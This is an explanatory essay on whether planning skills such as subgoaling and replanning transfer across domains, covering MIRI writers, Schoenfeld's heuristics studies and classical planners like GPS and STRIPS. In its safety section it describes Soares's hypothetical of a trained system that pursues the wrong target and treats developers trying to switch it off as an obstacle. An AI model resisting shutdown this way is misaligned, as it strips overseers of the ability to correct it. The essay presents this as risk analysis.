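# Domain-General Planning Skills: Subgoals, Error Correction, Information and Resources

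## The steering skills that are said to work in any domain

Outcome-steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular result, from varied starting points and despite obstacles. A person does this when they go to the airport to get to Oxford by evening, and a chess program does it when it finds a win whatever its opponent plays. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that this skill has the same parts whether the result is a checkmate, a cured patient or working software.

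The word "steering" is theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, describes intelligence as two kinds of work: anticipating what will happen, and bringing about what one is aiming at. The second kind is the subject here. Five candidate skills come up again and again when these writers and their colleagues describe it:

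- Backward chaining with subgoals: starting from the goal and asking repeatedly what would have to be true just before it. Each answer is a subgoal, an intermediate state that one seeks because it helps to reach the final goal.
- Obstacle spotting: noticing what stands, or soon will stand, between the present situation and the goal.
- Replanning: changing the remaining plan after an action fails or the situation changes.
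- Information gathering: finding out, before choosing, the facts that could change the choice.
- Resource acquisition: getting hold of the money, tools, time or help that a plan will need.

No single author gives exactly this list. It collects what they describe separately, and they cut the subject up in somewhat different ways.

### Where the list comes from

The clearest account of backward chaining is in *Consequentialist cognition*, Yudkowsky's entry on means-end reasoning in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. Here a consequentialist is not a follower of the moral theory but a reasoner that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y and prefers Y to the alternatives. To do this, it needs a forecast for each available action, a preference over the forecasted results, and a rule for choosing an action based on both. Backward chaining is one way to make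 the search for an action manageable. The reasoner starts at the desired event, works out which earlier events would probably cause it, and repeats this until it reaches something it can do now.

A chess program that searches far ahead fits the description, but only within chess. Arbital singles out human intelligence for forming chains that cross from one domain into another. A player can make a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive the car to the supermarket for milk. The money is a resource in the sense of the list above, since the player wants it for what it will buy.

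*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) is the source for obstacle spotting and replanning. Soares observes that the AI systems of that year did badly at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and showed little that looked like desire. He claims that these are more or less the same fact. He argues that the world is large and surprising, so any long plan keeps running into obstacles. Whoever finishes the plan has to notice each obstacle, understand it, remove it or find a way around it, and then turn back toward the original target.

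Soares calls this turning back "wanting". An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes the outcome from many different starting setups and despite many different obstacles. The definition concerns only behaviour, not feelings or inner states. Soares gives an example that he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, without needing a theory of its insides. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program that reaches checkmate however its opponent moves has some of it, within the game.

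Soares calls his own point vague and almost tautological, and he is partly right. If "wanting" means reliably reaching a target despite obstacles, then anything that reliably finishes long projects in an obstructive world counts as wanting something. He makes a more substantive claim in passing, that the way to succeed is probably to become a "robust generalist wrench-remover", where a wrench is an obstacle. The word "generalist" matters because one can also imagine a system that has learned a separate remedy for each obstacle.

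He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its training rewarded. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth divides general-purpose problem solving into efficient information gathering, along with building and updating a model of the world; searching for promising plans; and execution, which organisations call operations. He writes that a general-purpose problem-solver needs general-purpose versions of all of them. The essay then concentrates on search and why training might produce a general form of it. Execution is not listed separately among the five components, but it comes up when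 something goes wrong and forces a change of plan.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) discusses resources more directly. It concerns AI that could carry out scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In such work, different resources become the bottleneck at different times, and a change in what is available can call for a different approach. The report also explains why anyone would describe a task by its result. Exact instructions for baking a cake specify the actions, while a request for a cake specifies the outcome and leaves the steps to the baker. A cure for cancer can only be requested as an outcome, because nobody knows the steps.

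### Thirteen people, two days

Wentworth opens his essay with Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, settling neighbours' complaints at a party, shipping books abroad by Christmas, and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Most people could make a decent attempt at any of these without special training, which is why Wentworth thinks humans have some sort of general-purpose problem-solving capability. He gives the housing job only one line, so the details below are invented, but they are typical of organising an event.

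Backward chaining starts from the goal and works back to an action that can be taken now. Here the goal is for 13 people to be asleep in beds in two days. Just before that, they must have addresses and keys. Before that, somebody must have paid and the hosts must have confirmed, and before that, there must be a list of places with beds free on the right nights. The organiser can start on the list now, so the chain ends there.

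Obstacle spotting begins at about the same time. Few houses sleep 13, some hosts refuse bookings at short notice, one guest cannot climb stairs, and another lands at two in the morning, when no host will be awake to hand over a key. A good organiser notices the problem with the key on the first afternoon rather than when the guest phones that night.

Then the owner of an eight-bed house cancels. Replanning means keeping the parts of the plan that still hold (the five beds already confirmed elsewhere) and rebuilding the rest, perhaps with hotel rooms and friends' sofas, while the target stays the same. Moving the event online might be a good idea, but an organiser who did so would no longer be steering toward the original target of finding beds for 13 people.

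Gathering information here can be quick and useful, and part of the skill is judging which questions are worth the time. A two-minute message asking who already has somewhere to stay might cut the number who need a place from 13 to nine. A long questionnaire about mattress preferences would use up hours of a short deadline and change nothing.

As for resources, the organiser will want an approved budget, a credit card with a high enough limit, and a colleague to share the phone calls. These would help with almost any version of the plan, so it makes sense to secure them before knowing which version will work.

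The example also illustrates a technical point in Yudkowsky's account. Suppose that a hostel will certainly take 11 people, while a large house will take all 13 if its owner answers in time, and will otherwise leave everyone without a bed. To choose between them, the organiser needs to know more than that 13 beds are better than 11, and 11 better than none. They also need to know how much better, and how likely the owner is to answer in time. This is why Arbital notes that a coherent agent facing uncertain consequences needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. If forecasts were certain, a ranking would be enough.

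The five components overlap in practice. A planner who calls a host to ask about the stairs both gathers information and spots an obstacle. One who borrows a colleague for the afternoon acquires a resource, and the colleague then gathers information. So the components are better thought of as things a planner has to get done than as separate steps.

The same labels fit laboratory research. Gillen and Barnett give the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who discovered how the movement of ions produces the electrical signal in a nerve. To explain the signal, they needed the voltage across a cell's membrane, and to measure that, they needed an electrode inside the cell (backward chaining). Most nerve cells are too small to take one (an obstacle). The observation that some squid have enormous nerve fibres (information) let researchers switch to a different animal (replanning), provided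 they could get the squid and build the electrodes (resources). Did Hodgkin and Huxley use the same skills as a person booking hostels, or do the five labels fit anything done on purpose?

### Domains, and what it takes to cross them

A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, actions and rules, such as chess, surgery or software. The term refers to what a mind deals with, whatever type of thinking it uses. The essay *Are there cognitive realms?* uses a separate word, "realm", for a type of thinking. The distinction matters here because the same kind of thinking can work for tasks in different domains.

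The distance between two domains is harder to judge. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* calls two domains separate if it is possible to learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. By that test, blue cars and red cars are hardly two domains. Almost any method that works for one works for the other, and an agent that could reason only about blue cars would need an extra part to stop it from reasoning about red ones. People disagree about harder cases, such as whether an AI that designs cars well is most of the way to designing aeroplanes. They also disagree about whether the first AI with superhuman skill at engineering cars, including their software, would match humans at inventing mathematical proofs, or would have to understand most of what one needs to manipulate human psychology. Arbital calls such judgements "theory-laden" because they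 depend on what a person already believes about minds.

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as if Benito's two frantic days make him quicker at finding rooms for 20 people next spring. Far transfer is between dissimilar tasks. It would be far transfer, and much more surprising, if those two days made him better at designing an experiment on squid nerves. People dispute how far apart tasks are, and therefore where near transfer ends and far transfer begins, so anyone reporting an experiment on transfer has to name the tasks used.

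In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. AI companies now combine the two by giving language models tasks such as programming and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

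Gillen and Barnett put both under the heading of behavioural training, in which developers run a model, give feedback on its output and update it. This feedback doesn't determine what kind of process produces the output. Yudkowsky's example is a system that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement. It may have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle differently, and may only be repeating whatever won last time. As long as Pong stays the same, the system appears to choose its moves in order to win. Arbital calls such a system "pseudoconsequentialist". The difference shows when the environment changes, because the system has no forecast with which to correct habits that were selected for their past results.

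### What depends on the answer

If the five components are reusable, a system that learns to steer in one area gains much of what it needs to steer in others. It would still lack local facts, such as which hosts refuse late bookings or how to insert an electrode, but it would know how to notice those gaps and work on filling them. If the components are only labels, the system can remain competent only in the areas its training covered, and each new area needs separate training.

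According to Arbital, people who give a lot of credit to general intelligence are inspired by the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are far better at a long list of apparently unrelated things, and a single underlying competence would explain this. People on the other side point to chess programs that cannot play Go, and to AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but cannot drive a car. They suspect that humans use general intelligence on everything because they have no other tool, and that specialised designs would be a more natural route to a superhuman engineer.

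According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading AI companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to delicate social situations. Reaching that goal is much faster and cheaper if practice at programming also teaches a model to plan experiments and run projects than if every occupation needs its own training tasks and rewards.

Whether these skills work across domains also matters for safety. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can likely overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". How far this argument extends depends on how wide the class is, and Soares assumes a very wide one. In his scenario, developers build a system that excels at removing obstacles, discover that it is pursuing the wrong target, and try to switch it off. The system then treats them as another obstacle.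 For this to result from training on software projects, for example, what the system learned from failed builds and missing files has to carry over to people who want to stop it.

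## What it means for a planning skill to be general

The five labels fit both an organiser looking for 13 beds and two scientists measuring the voltage inside a squid's nerve. Someone who concludes from this that planning is a general skill could mean at least four things:

- Shared description: the same words truly describe what happens in both domains, whatever does it.
- Shared procedure: the planner follows the same sequence of abstract steps in both.
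- Shared mechanism: the same physical or computational parts do the work in both.
- Transferable skill: competence learned in one domain raises performance in the other, with little or no new learning.

If the same labels fit planning in different domains, that shows only that the domains share a description. A company saves money on training, and a system that learned on software gets better at evading people, only if the skill transfers. Shared description and transfer are easy to confuse because "planning works the same way everywhere" could mean any of the four things.

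### Engines, jade and copied code

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster wheel all turn other forms of energy into motion, and a rock does not. These engines have very little else in common internally, so expertise in one is of limited use with another. Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that predicts and steers as intelligent, and they stress that the stock market, the chess program Stockfish and a human brain have little in common internally. Their definition therefore implies only that these systems can all be described as predicting and steering.

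According to a footnote in the supplement, some parts of good steering may not depend on the destination, since an instructor can teach people to drive wherever they hope to go. Such a skill is general across goals but not necessarily across domains, because someone who can drive to any address may still be unable to land a plane.

Philosophers use the example of jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ in chemical composition. The name is useful to jewellers, but a geologist who had melted a hundred pieces of jade, all of them jadeite, would have no reason to expect nephrite to melt at the same temperature. If "replanning" likewise names different skills in different domains, a hundred experiments on replanning in chess are evidence only about chess.

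The same description can apply to behaviour produced by different procedures. Another page of the supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, gives the example of two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises a separate route to each place she needs, such as the hardware store and the grocery. Beth studies a map and works out her routes from it. "She drove to the hardware store" is true of both, but Alice recalled a list of turns and Beth planned a path.

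A procedure can also be shared without a shared mechanism. Suppose a programmer writes a routine for sorting names and pastes it into a payroll program and a library catalogue. Both programs now sort names by the same steps, but if the programmer later fixes a bug in the payroll copy, the catalogue still has it. Game-playing AI provides a real case. The supplement points out that a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo also broke records in chess, and takes this as a sign that the method was more general than its predecessors. The method was more general as a way of building players, but the developers trained a fresh network for each game, and nothing the Go network had learned helped the chess network.

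Two kinds of planning can rely on the same mechanism without practice at one improving the other. A laptop runs a chess program and a spreadsheet on the same processor, but improving the chess program doesn't improve the spreadsheet. Parts of the brain could likewise be active during every kind of planning without storing anything learned from one kind that would help with another.

### One heuristic, three problems

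The best evidence that planning skills are only labels comes from mathematics teaching. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya described heuristics, rules that guide a search toward promising options without guaranteeing success. They include working backwards and breaking a problem into parts, which closely resemble backward chaining and setting subgoals. Mathematicians recognised their own habits in the book.

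In *Learning to think mathematically*, a survey of research, Alan Schoenfeld (1992) reports that studies through the 1970s found little evidence that teaching heuristics improved problem solving. He also quotes Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who wrote that researchers in his field revered Pólya but ignored his work because they found it too informal to build on.

Schoenfeld argues that Pólya's descriptions let people recognise a strategy they already use but lack the detail a newcomer needs to carry it out. His example is the advice to examine special cases when a problem is unfamiliar. He gives three problems where this advice works, and working through them shows how little it specifies.

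The first problem is to find a formula for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n+1)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It helps to try small values of n in order. One term gives 1/2, two give 5/6, three give 23/24 and four give 119/120. These totals fall short of 1 by 1/2!, 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5!, so the formula is probably 1 − 1/(n+1)!. To prove it, one checks that adding the next term, (n+1)/(n+2)!, always reduces the gap from 1/(n+1)! to 1/(n+2)!. It does, because 1/(n+1)! equals (n+2)/(n+2)!, and subtracting (n+1)/(n+2)! leaves 1/(n+2)!.

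The second problem is to find how the roots of a polynomial are related to the roots of the polynomial with the same coefficients in reverse order (a root is a value of x that makes the polynomial zero). Trying n = 1, 2, 3 again, this time as the highest power of x, can lead to what Schoenfeld calls a wild goose chase, since the general formulas for roots soon become complicated. It helps to try a polynomial that is easy to factor instead. For example, x² − 5x + 6 is (x − 2)(x − 3), with roots 2 and 3. Reversing the coefficients gives 6x² − 5x + 1, which is (2x − 1)(3x − 1), with roots 1/2 and 1/3. The new roots are the reciprocals of the old ones, which suggests a general result to prove.

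In the third problem, a sequence starts with any two numbers, and each later number is the average of the previous two. The task is to find whether the sequence settles down, and where. The terms get complicated if the starting numbers are written as letters, but starting with 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16, ... Each jump is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, and the sequence approaches 2/3. Changing the starting numbers only shifts and scales the sequence, so it always settles two thirds of the way from the first number to the second.

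"Examine special cases" accurately describes all three solutions, but learning to try n = 1, 2, 3 does not teach a student to pick factorable polynomials, or to see that 0 and 1 are harmless starting values. Schoenfeld says that one could find a dozen more strategies under this heading, and that the same is true of almost all of Pólya's heuristics.

### What Schoenfeld's students learned

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether students can learn such strategies. He recruited seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley and randomly assigned four to heuristics training. Over two weeks, all seven worked on the same 20 practice problems for the same amount of time and saw the same solutions. The four also received a list of five strategies, with notes showing where each solution used one. Before and after the training,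 every student attempted five test problems while thinking aloud, with 20 minutes per problem.

All four trained students solved at least two more problems on the second test than on the first. Among the three controls, one solved one more, one solved the same number and one solved one fewer. If the training had made no difference, all four trained students would improve more than every control by chance once in 35 times.

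Some strategies worked better than others. One test problem asked how many subsets a set of n elements has, and trying small values of n reveals the pattern. All four trained students solved it. None of the controls solved it or even tried small values, though they had seen four practice problems solved that way and could later quote some of them nearly word for word. Another problem had four variables and became easy once a student considered the one-variable version. Three of the four trained students solved it, and one control came close after working out the strategy on her own.

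The fifth strategy on the list was to establish subgoals. In one test problem for it, students had to prove that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by six, which can be done by showing that the product is divisible by two and by three. The training made no clear difference here. Schoenfeld concluded that "subgoals" was "merely a convenient label for a whole class of related but different skills", and that it had been naive to look for transfer after five practice problems.

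He also found that knowing a strategy was not enough. One trained student was fully able to use the fewer-variables strategy and had the list in front of her, but she went straight to algebra and looked at the list only when the experimenter interrupted after five minutes. Part of the skill is noticing when to use a strategy, and the cues differ from problem to problem.

The experiment had only seven students, and the two groups differed in more than the list of strategies. The trained students practised one strategy per session, while the controls met the problems in scrambled order. Only the trained students got reminders to look at their strategies at the five-minute interruptions. Schoenfeld also chose test problems that resembled the practice problems, partly because earlier studies had found disappointing transfer. So the experiment is decent evidence that students can learn some narrow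 strategies, but almost no evidence about whether a broad one exists.

Schoenfeld's later courses had more encouraging results. In *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (2013), he reports that students could solve more unfamiliar problems, and harder ones, after taking them. He had broken Pólya's strategies into more specific ones. "Try to solve an easier related problem", for instance, covers at least a dozen ways of making a problem easier, and he found that he could teach each one. In his view, students who had learned these separate strategies had mastered Pólya's broader one.

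This leaves open whether learning eleven of the twelve helps a student learn the last one. If the twelfth takes as long to learn as the first did, the heuristic's name only groups separate skills under one label. If it takes much less time, the student has learned something the eleven have in common. Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment did not test which is true, and the answer matters more for the generality of planning than whether anyone can teach the heuristic by name.

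He also thinks that some aspects of problem solving are common to different subjects. His survey describes a reader who loses the thread and goes back a page, a writer who notices that an article has wandered from its outline, and a mathematician who realises that a problem is harder than it looked and starts again. "At this level of description", he writes, the three are doing much the same thing, checking their progress and changing course if it is poor. This is replanning, though he claims only that the three cases share a description. In 2013 he recalled conjecturing that his framework for explaining success and failure (knowledge, strategies, self-monitoring and beliefs) would fit problem solving in every domain, while accepting that the knowledge and heuristics differ between domains such as physics and mathematics.

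### McPeck and Ennis

The philosopher of education John McPeck argued that a general thinking skill is impossible in principle. He was criticizing critical thinking courses, which teach students to assess arguments on any subject. In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), he wrote that "thinking is always thinking about X", and that X is always something in particular and never "everything in general". He concluded that there is no general critical thinking skill for these courses to teach. The same reasoning would rule out a general planning skill, because planning is always planning something in particular.

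The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Richard Paul (1985), in *McPeck's Mistakes*, replied that nobody can write without writing about something either, yet few people think this makes a general composition course nonsense. He also doubted that each problem belongs to one subject. Alcoholism, for example, can be a disease, a crime, a moral failing or an escape, and no specialist has the authority to say which expertise applies. Paul's analogy refutes McPeck's inference, but it does not show that a general skill exists, because a composition course might be teaching a bundle of narrow skills, as Schoenfeld's courses did.

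Robert Ennis, whose account of critical thinking McPeck had attacked, gave a more useful reply by asking what "subject specific" means. In 1989 he distinguished three versions of the claim that thinking skills are subject specific. Roughly, the domain version concerns how people learn, and holds that thinking skills depend on background knowledge and do not readily transfer. The epistemological version holds that what counts as a good reason differs between fields. The conceptual version, which is McPeck's, holds that the idea of a general skill makes no sense. Ennis found valuable insights in the first two, but thought that all three relied on words that were too vague ("domain", "field" and "subject"). He favours teaching critical thinking both in a separate course and within existing subjects.

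Of these versions, experiments on learning can test only the domain version. A football comparison in LSE's *Why students should not be taught general critical thinking skills* (2017) suggests that the answer might depend on the standard one sets. The article argues that a professional left-back would be lost as a striker, because split-second decisions draw on thousands of hours of practice in one position. But it accepts that amateurs in a friendly match can swap positions without much harm. Planning might work the same way, with a general competence that lets a person make a passable attempt in most domains but excel in none. Wentworth's list of odd jobs supports only the claim about passable attempts.

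### Lumping and splitting

In an online conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed about whether someone who does not know how planning works inside a mind should assume it is one skill or many. Ngo had suggested that an AI might become far better than humans at proving theorems without acquiring any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate was predictably biased, because someone who does not know what theorem-proving requires will imagine that the abilities involved are "more disjoint than they actually are". He said that if Ngo knew how people reuse their reasoning about stone handaxes and other humans when they prove theorems, Ngo would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at theorems would extend to handaxes and humans. Earlier, Yudkowsky had pointed out that people can design cars even though the human brain,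 which has a visual cortex, has no "Car Design Cortex".

Ngo accepted the point and added that there is also a bias in the other direction. When we don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, he said, we tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example that went against his own side. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas for sight and hearing, would be much more inclined, he said, to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

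Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo said which bias is larger, and it is hard to see how anyone could without knowing the mechanisms. If a common mechanism exists, people who overlook it will underestimate transfer, as Yudkowsky argued, but his argument gives no independent reason to believe that one exists. Ngo's argument has the same limitation in reverse, because it gives no independent reason to believe that a common mechanism is missing. He imagined an agent that reasons well for hours but loses track of its work after a week, because nobody trained it to keep going for longer. An observer who saw only the first afternoon would credit it with a general ability to pursue projects.

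Guesses about particular cases can be wrong too. Yudkowsky remarked that he would have liked to say a language model might learn to predict the answer to 27 × 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. But Codex, a programming model of the time, had shown that the two skills were very close.

### Four tests

Four tests can reduce the guesswork in judging whether a planning skill is general across two tasks, A and B: whether training in A helps in B, whether damage to one part impairs both, whether changing one internal part changes both, and whether B is learned faster after A. In the example of Alice and Beth, A is the drive to the hardware store and B is the drive to the grocery.

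The training test is used to find out whether skill learned on one task transfers to another. Once Beth has studied the map to find the hardware store, she can find the grocery too, while Alice, who memorised a route to the hardware store, has to memorise another. But training on one task may help with another for reasons unrelated to planning. For example, a nurse who takes up fiction will probably write convincing hospital scenes because she knows hospitals. A good experiment therefore uses a second task in which facts from the first are useless, and compares the trained group with people who spent the same time on something else.

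Damage can help show whether tasks share a mechanism. If Beth forgets where the river runs, several of her routes go wrong together, whereas Alice can forget the way to the grocery and still reach the hardware store. But tasks can also fail together because they share something other than a planner. Unplugging a laptop stops both its chess program and its spreadsheet, though the power cable does no planning. Damage is therefore evidence of a shared planner only if it spares tasks that are just as demanding in other ways but need no planning.

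Changing an internal part of a system can also provide evidence about whether tasks share a mechanism, and it can show what the part contributes as well as whether the system needs it. If one entry in Beth's mental map were changed so that she believed the bridge was closed, every route that crossed the bridge should shift in a predictable direction. Changing one turn in Alice's route to the hardware store would leave her route to the grocery as it was. Researchers can't edit a driver's memory this precisely, but they can edit the numbers inside an artificial neural network.

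The learning-speed test also measures transferable skill, and it catches cases that the training test misses. A programmer who knows one language may be useless in a second language on the first morning but fluent within a month, while a beginner would need a year. The supplement's page on general intelligence recommends judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. It also states that no mature formal theory of generality exists, so there is no agreed scale for the result.

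None of the four tests can establish whether two tasks share a procedure. To find out, one has to observe the steps, as Schoenfeld did by having his students think aloud, or try a case where the candidate procedures would produce different results. For example, naming a shop that neither Alice nor Beth has visited would reveal the difference between them.

The tests can also give different results for the same pair of tasks. A surgeon might have a small stroke that spares her memory and attention but leaves her unable to play chess or schedule operations. If years of chess had never made her better at scheduling, the two tasks would share a brain mechanism but not a skill, and chess lessons would not help surgeons schedule operations.

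## Subgoals and backward chaining

Computer scientists have written backward chaining as an exact procedure since the 1950s. Anyone with the code can read a program's steps directly, which isn't possible with a person's planning. For this component at least, it is therefore possible to separate what stays the same across domains from what someone has to supply for each new one.

### Means–ends analysis

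Allen Newell, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw created a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS) at the RAND Corporation in 1957. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described how it worked. Its method, means–ends analysis, is a loop:

1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick out a difference between them.
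2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that type.
3. If the action is possible now, take it and return to step 1.
4. If it isn't, make a subgoal of reaching a situation in which it is possible, and run the same loop on the subgoal.

Newell and Simon's best-known illustration is a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone. The parent arrives at the phone call, which has no obvious connection with nursery school, by going through the same four steps several times.

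GPS used the same loop on logic proofs and river-crossing puzzles, but for the lookup in step 2, a person had to tell the program which differences mattered in each type of task and which actions reduced them. Newell was not satisfied that he had a general theory of thinking. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that kept GPS and its contemporaries from becoming one, and he was still working on them in his last book, in 1990.

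### Searching backward from the goal

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planning program for a robot named Shakey. STRIPS describes a state as a set of facts. It describes each action by its preconditions (facts that must be true before the action), the facts it adds, and the facts it deletes. Later planners kept this way of describing problems.

This format allows an exact version of backward chaining, which planning researchers call regression. Let g be the set of facts that the planner wants to be true. An action is relevant if it adds at least one fact in g and deletes none of them. If the planner decides that this action will come last, the new goal set is

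g′ = (g − what the action adds) + the action's preconditions.

The planner removes from the goal set any facts the action provides and adds the facts it requires. It repeats this until every fact in the goal set is already true.

Take the guest who lands at two in the morning. Suppose that her host has left the key at an all-night office, and that she is now at the railway station with five possible actions:

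| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from the station to the office | at station | at office | at station |
| Take a taxi from the station to the house | at station | at house | at station |
| Collect the key | at office | has key | nothing |
| Walk from the office to the house | at office | at house | at office |
| Enter the house | at house, has key | inside | at house |

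The goal set is {inside}. Only entering the house adds that fact, so the new set is the preconditions for entering, {at house, has key}. Walking from the office adds "at house" and deletes nothing in the set, which gives {at office, has key}. Collecting the key reduces this to {at office}, and walking from the station reduces it to {at station}, which is already true. Reversing the order of these actions gives the plan: walk to the office, collect the key, walk to the house, enter.

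Even here the planner has to choose between actions. When the subgoal is {at house, has key}, taking the taxi is relevant too, but it leads to {at station, has key}, and the guest can't get the key without leaving the station for good. Collecting the key is also relevant, but it leads to {at house, at office}, which would require her to be in two places at once. The rule allows this subgoal, so the planner finds out that it is impossible only when no relevant actions are left.

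Working backward helps when most possible actions have nothing to do with the goal. A guest at a real station could also buy coffee or board any of 40 trains, but none of these puts her inside the house. Planners that search forward can waste a lot of time on irrelevant facts and actions. The program in *Distributed Coordination of Heterogeneous Agents Using a Semantic Overlay Network* avoids this by working back from the goal to collect the relevant actions, then searching forward with them.

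### The price of finding a subgoal

Suppose a planner has 10 options at each step and needs 6 steps to reach its goal. It has 10⁶, or a million, sequences to consider. If it knows a state that a successful plan passes through after three steps, it can search for each half separately. It then has 10³ + 10³ = 2,000 sequences to consider, which is 500 times fewer.

But the planner also has to find the halfway point. If there are 1,000 candidates and it tests each one by searching both halves, the total amount of search is 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10⁶, twice as much as with no subgoal. With 500 candidates, the two methods would require the same amount. Even a rough guide can help a lot, since a rule that always puts the right candidate among its top ten would reduce the total to 20,000 at most.

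A planner can find the halfway point without guessing by searching three steps forward from the start and three steps back from the goal, then looking for a state that both searches reach. This also takes about 2,000 sequences, plus the memory to store the states. It works well for a sliding-tile puzzle, where the goal is a single arrangement and every move can be undone, but badly for chess, because the player would have to work back from an enormous number of checkmate positions.

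In most problems, how much effort subgoals save depends on knowing which one to pick. This may be why Schoenfeld's students did not clearly benefit from the advice to establish subgoals. The advice is easy to follow, but it omits the hard part, which is choosing the right subgoal.

### Subgoals that interfere

A good set of subgoals can still mislead a planner that works on them one at a time. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

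The goal divides naturally into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off B again before it can put B on C, which undoes the first subgoal. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of a stack with C and B on top. To free A, it has to take B off C again.

The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first move works toward "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this plan.

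Regression finds the plan because it keeps both subgoals in the set at once. Working back from {A on B, B on C}, the planner can make "put A on B" the last move. The new set then contains "B on C" and the requirements that A and B have nothing on top of them. The planner can make "put B on C" the move before that without conflicting with any of these. The only requirement still unmet is that A have nothing on top of it, and moving C to the table meets it. However, the planner has to search through combinations of subgoals, and there are many more combinations than subgoals.

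### Estimates from an easier problem

A planner that can't try everything needs a heuristic for judging which states look promising. For any problem described in the STRIPS format, the planner can derive one mechanically, so people don't have to design a separate heuristic for each domain. It drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier version, and uses the length of that solution to estimate how many steps the original needs. Wentworth relies heavily on this method in his argument that training tends to produce general-purpose search.

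The most common version is delete relaxation, in which the planner ignores the deletions that actions make, so facts that become true stay true. In the example, the guest who walks to the office is at the office and still at the station. To find which facts are reachable, the planner starts with those that are true now, adds everything that the possible actions would add, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so there can be at most one more round than there are facts.

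If the guest takes the taxi from the railway station, she arrives at the house without a key, where none of the five actions is possible, even in the easier problem. The planner can therefore reject the taxi without searching further. If she walks to the office, both the easier problem and the real one can be solved in three more actions.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose the guest has to collect the key and then return to the station to meet a friend. In the relaxed problem she still counts as being at the station after she leaves, so the plan omits the walk back. More generally, the relaxation hides the kind of interference that causes the Sussman anomaly, because one action can no longer undo the effects of another. The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, but it can be far shorter. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so practical planners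 usually use a reasonably short one.

No heuristic is likely to make planning fast for every problem. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. In some problems, even writing out the plan takes too long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is over a trillion for 40 disks.

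Bylander's result concerns the worst case, and he also identified restricted types of problem that a program can solve quickly, one of which covers a slightly modified version of the blocks puzzle. But the result still limits what "general planning skill" can mean. Almost certainly, no planner is efficient on every describable problem. At best, a planner could be efficient on the problems people care about, and only if those problems share some helpful structure.

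### The procedure and the description

The regression rule and the trick of ignoring deletions are the same for keys and blocks. In the International Planning Competition, first held in 1998, entrants run one program on problems from many domains, and the program gets only a description of each. This is a very clear case of a shared procedure. It is also a shared mechanism, since the same code runs on every problem.

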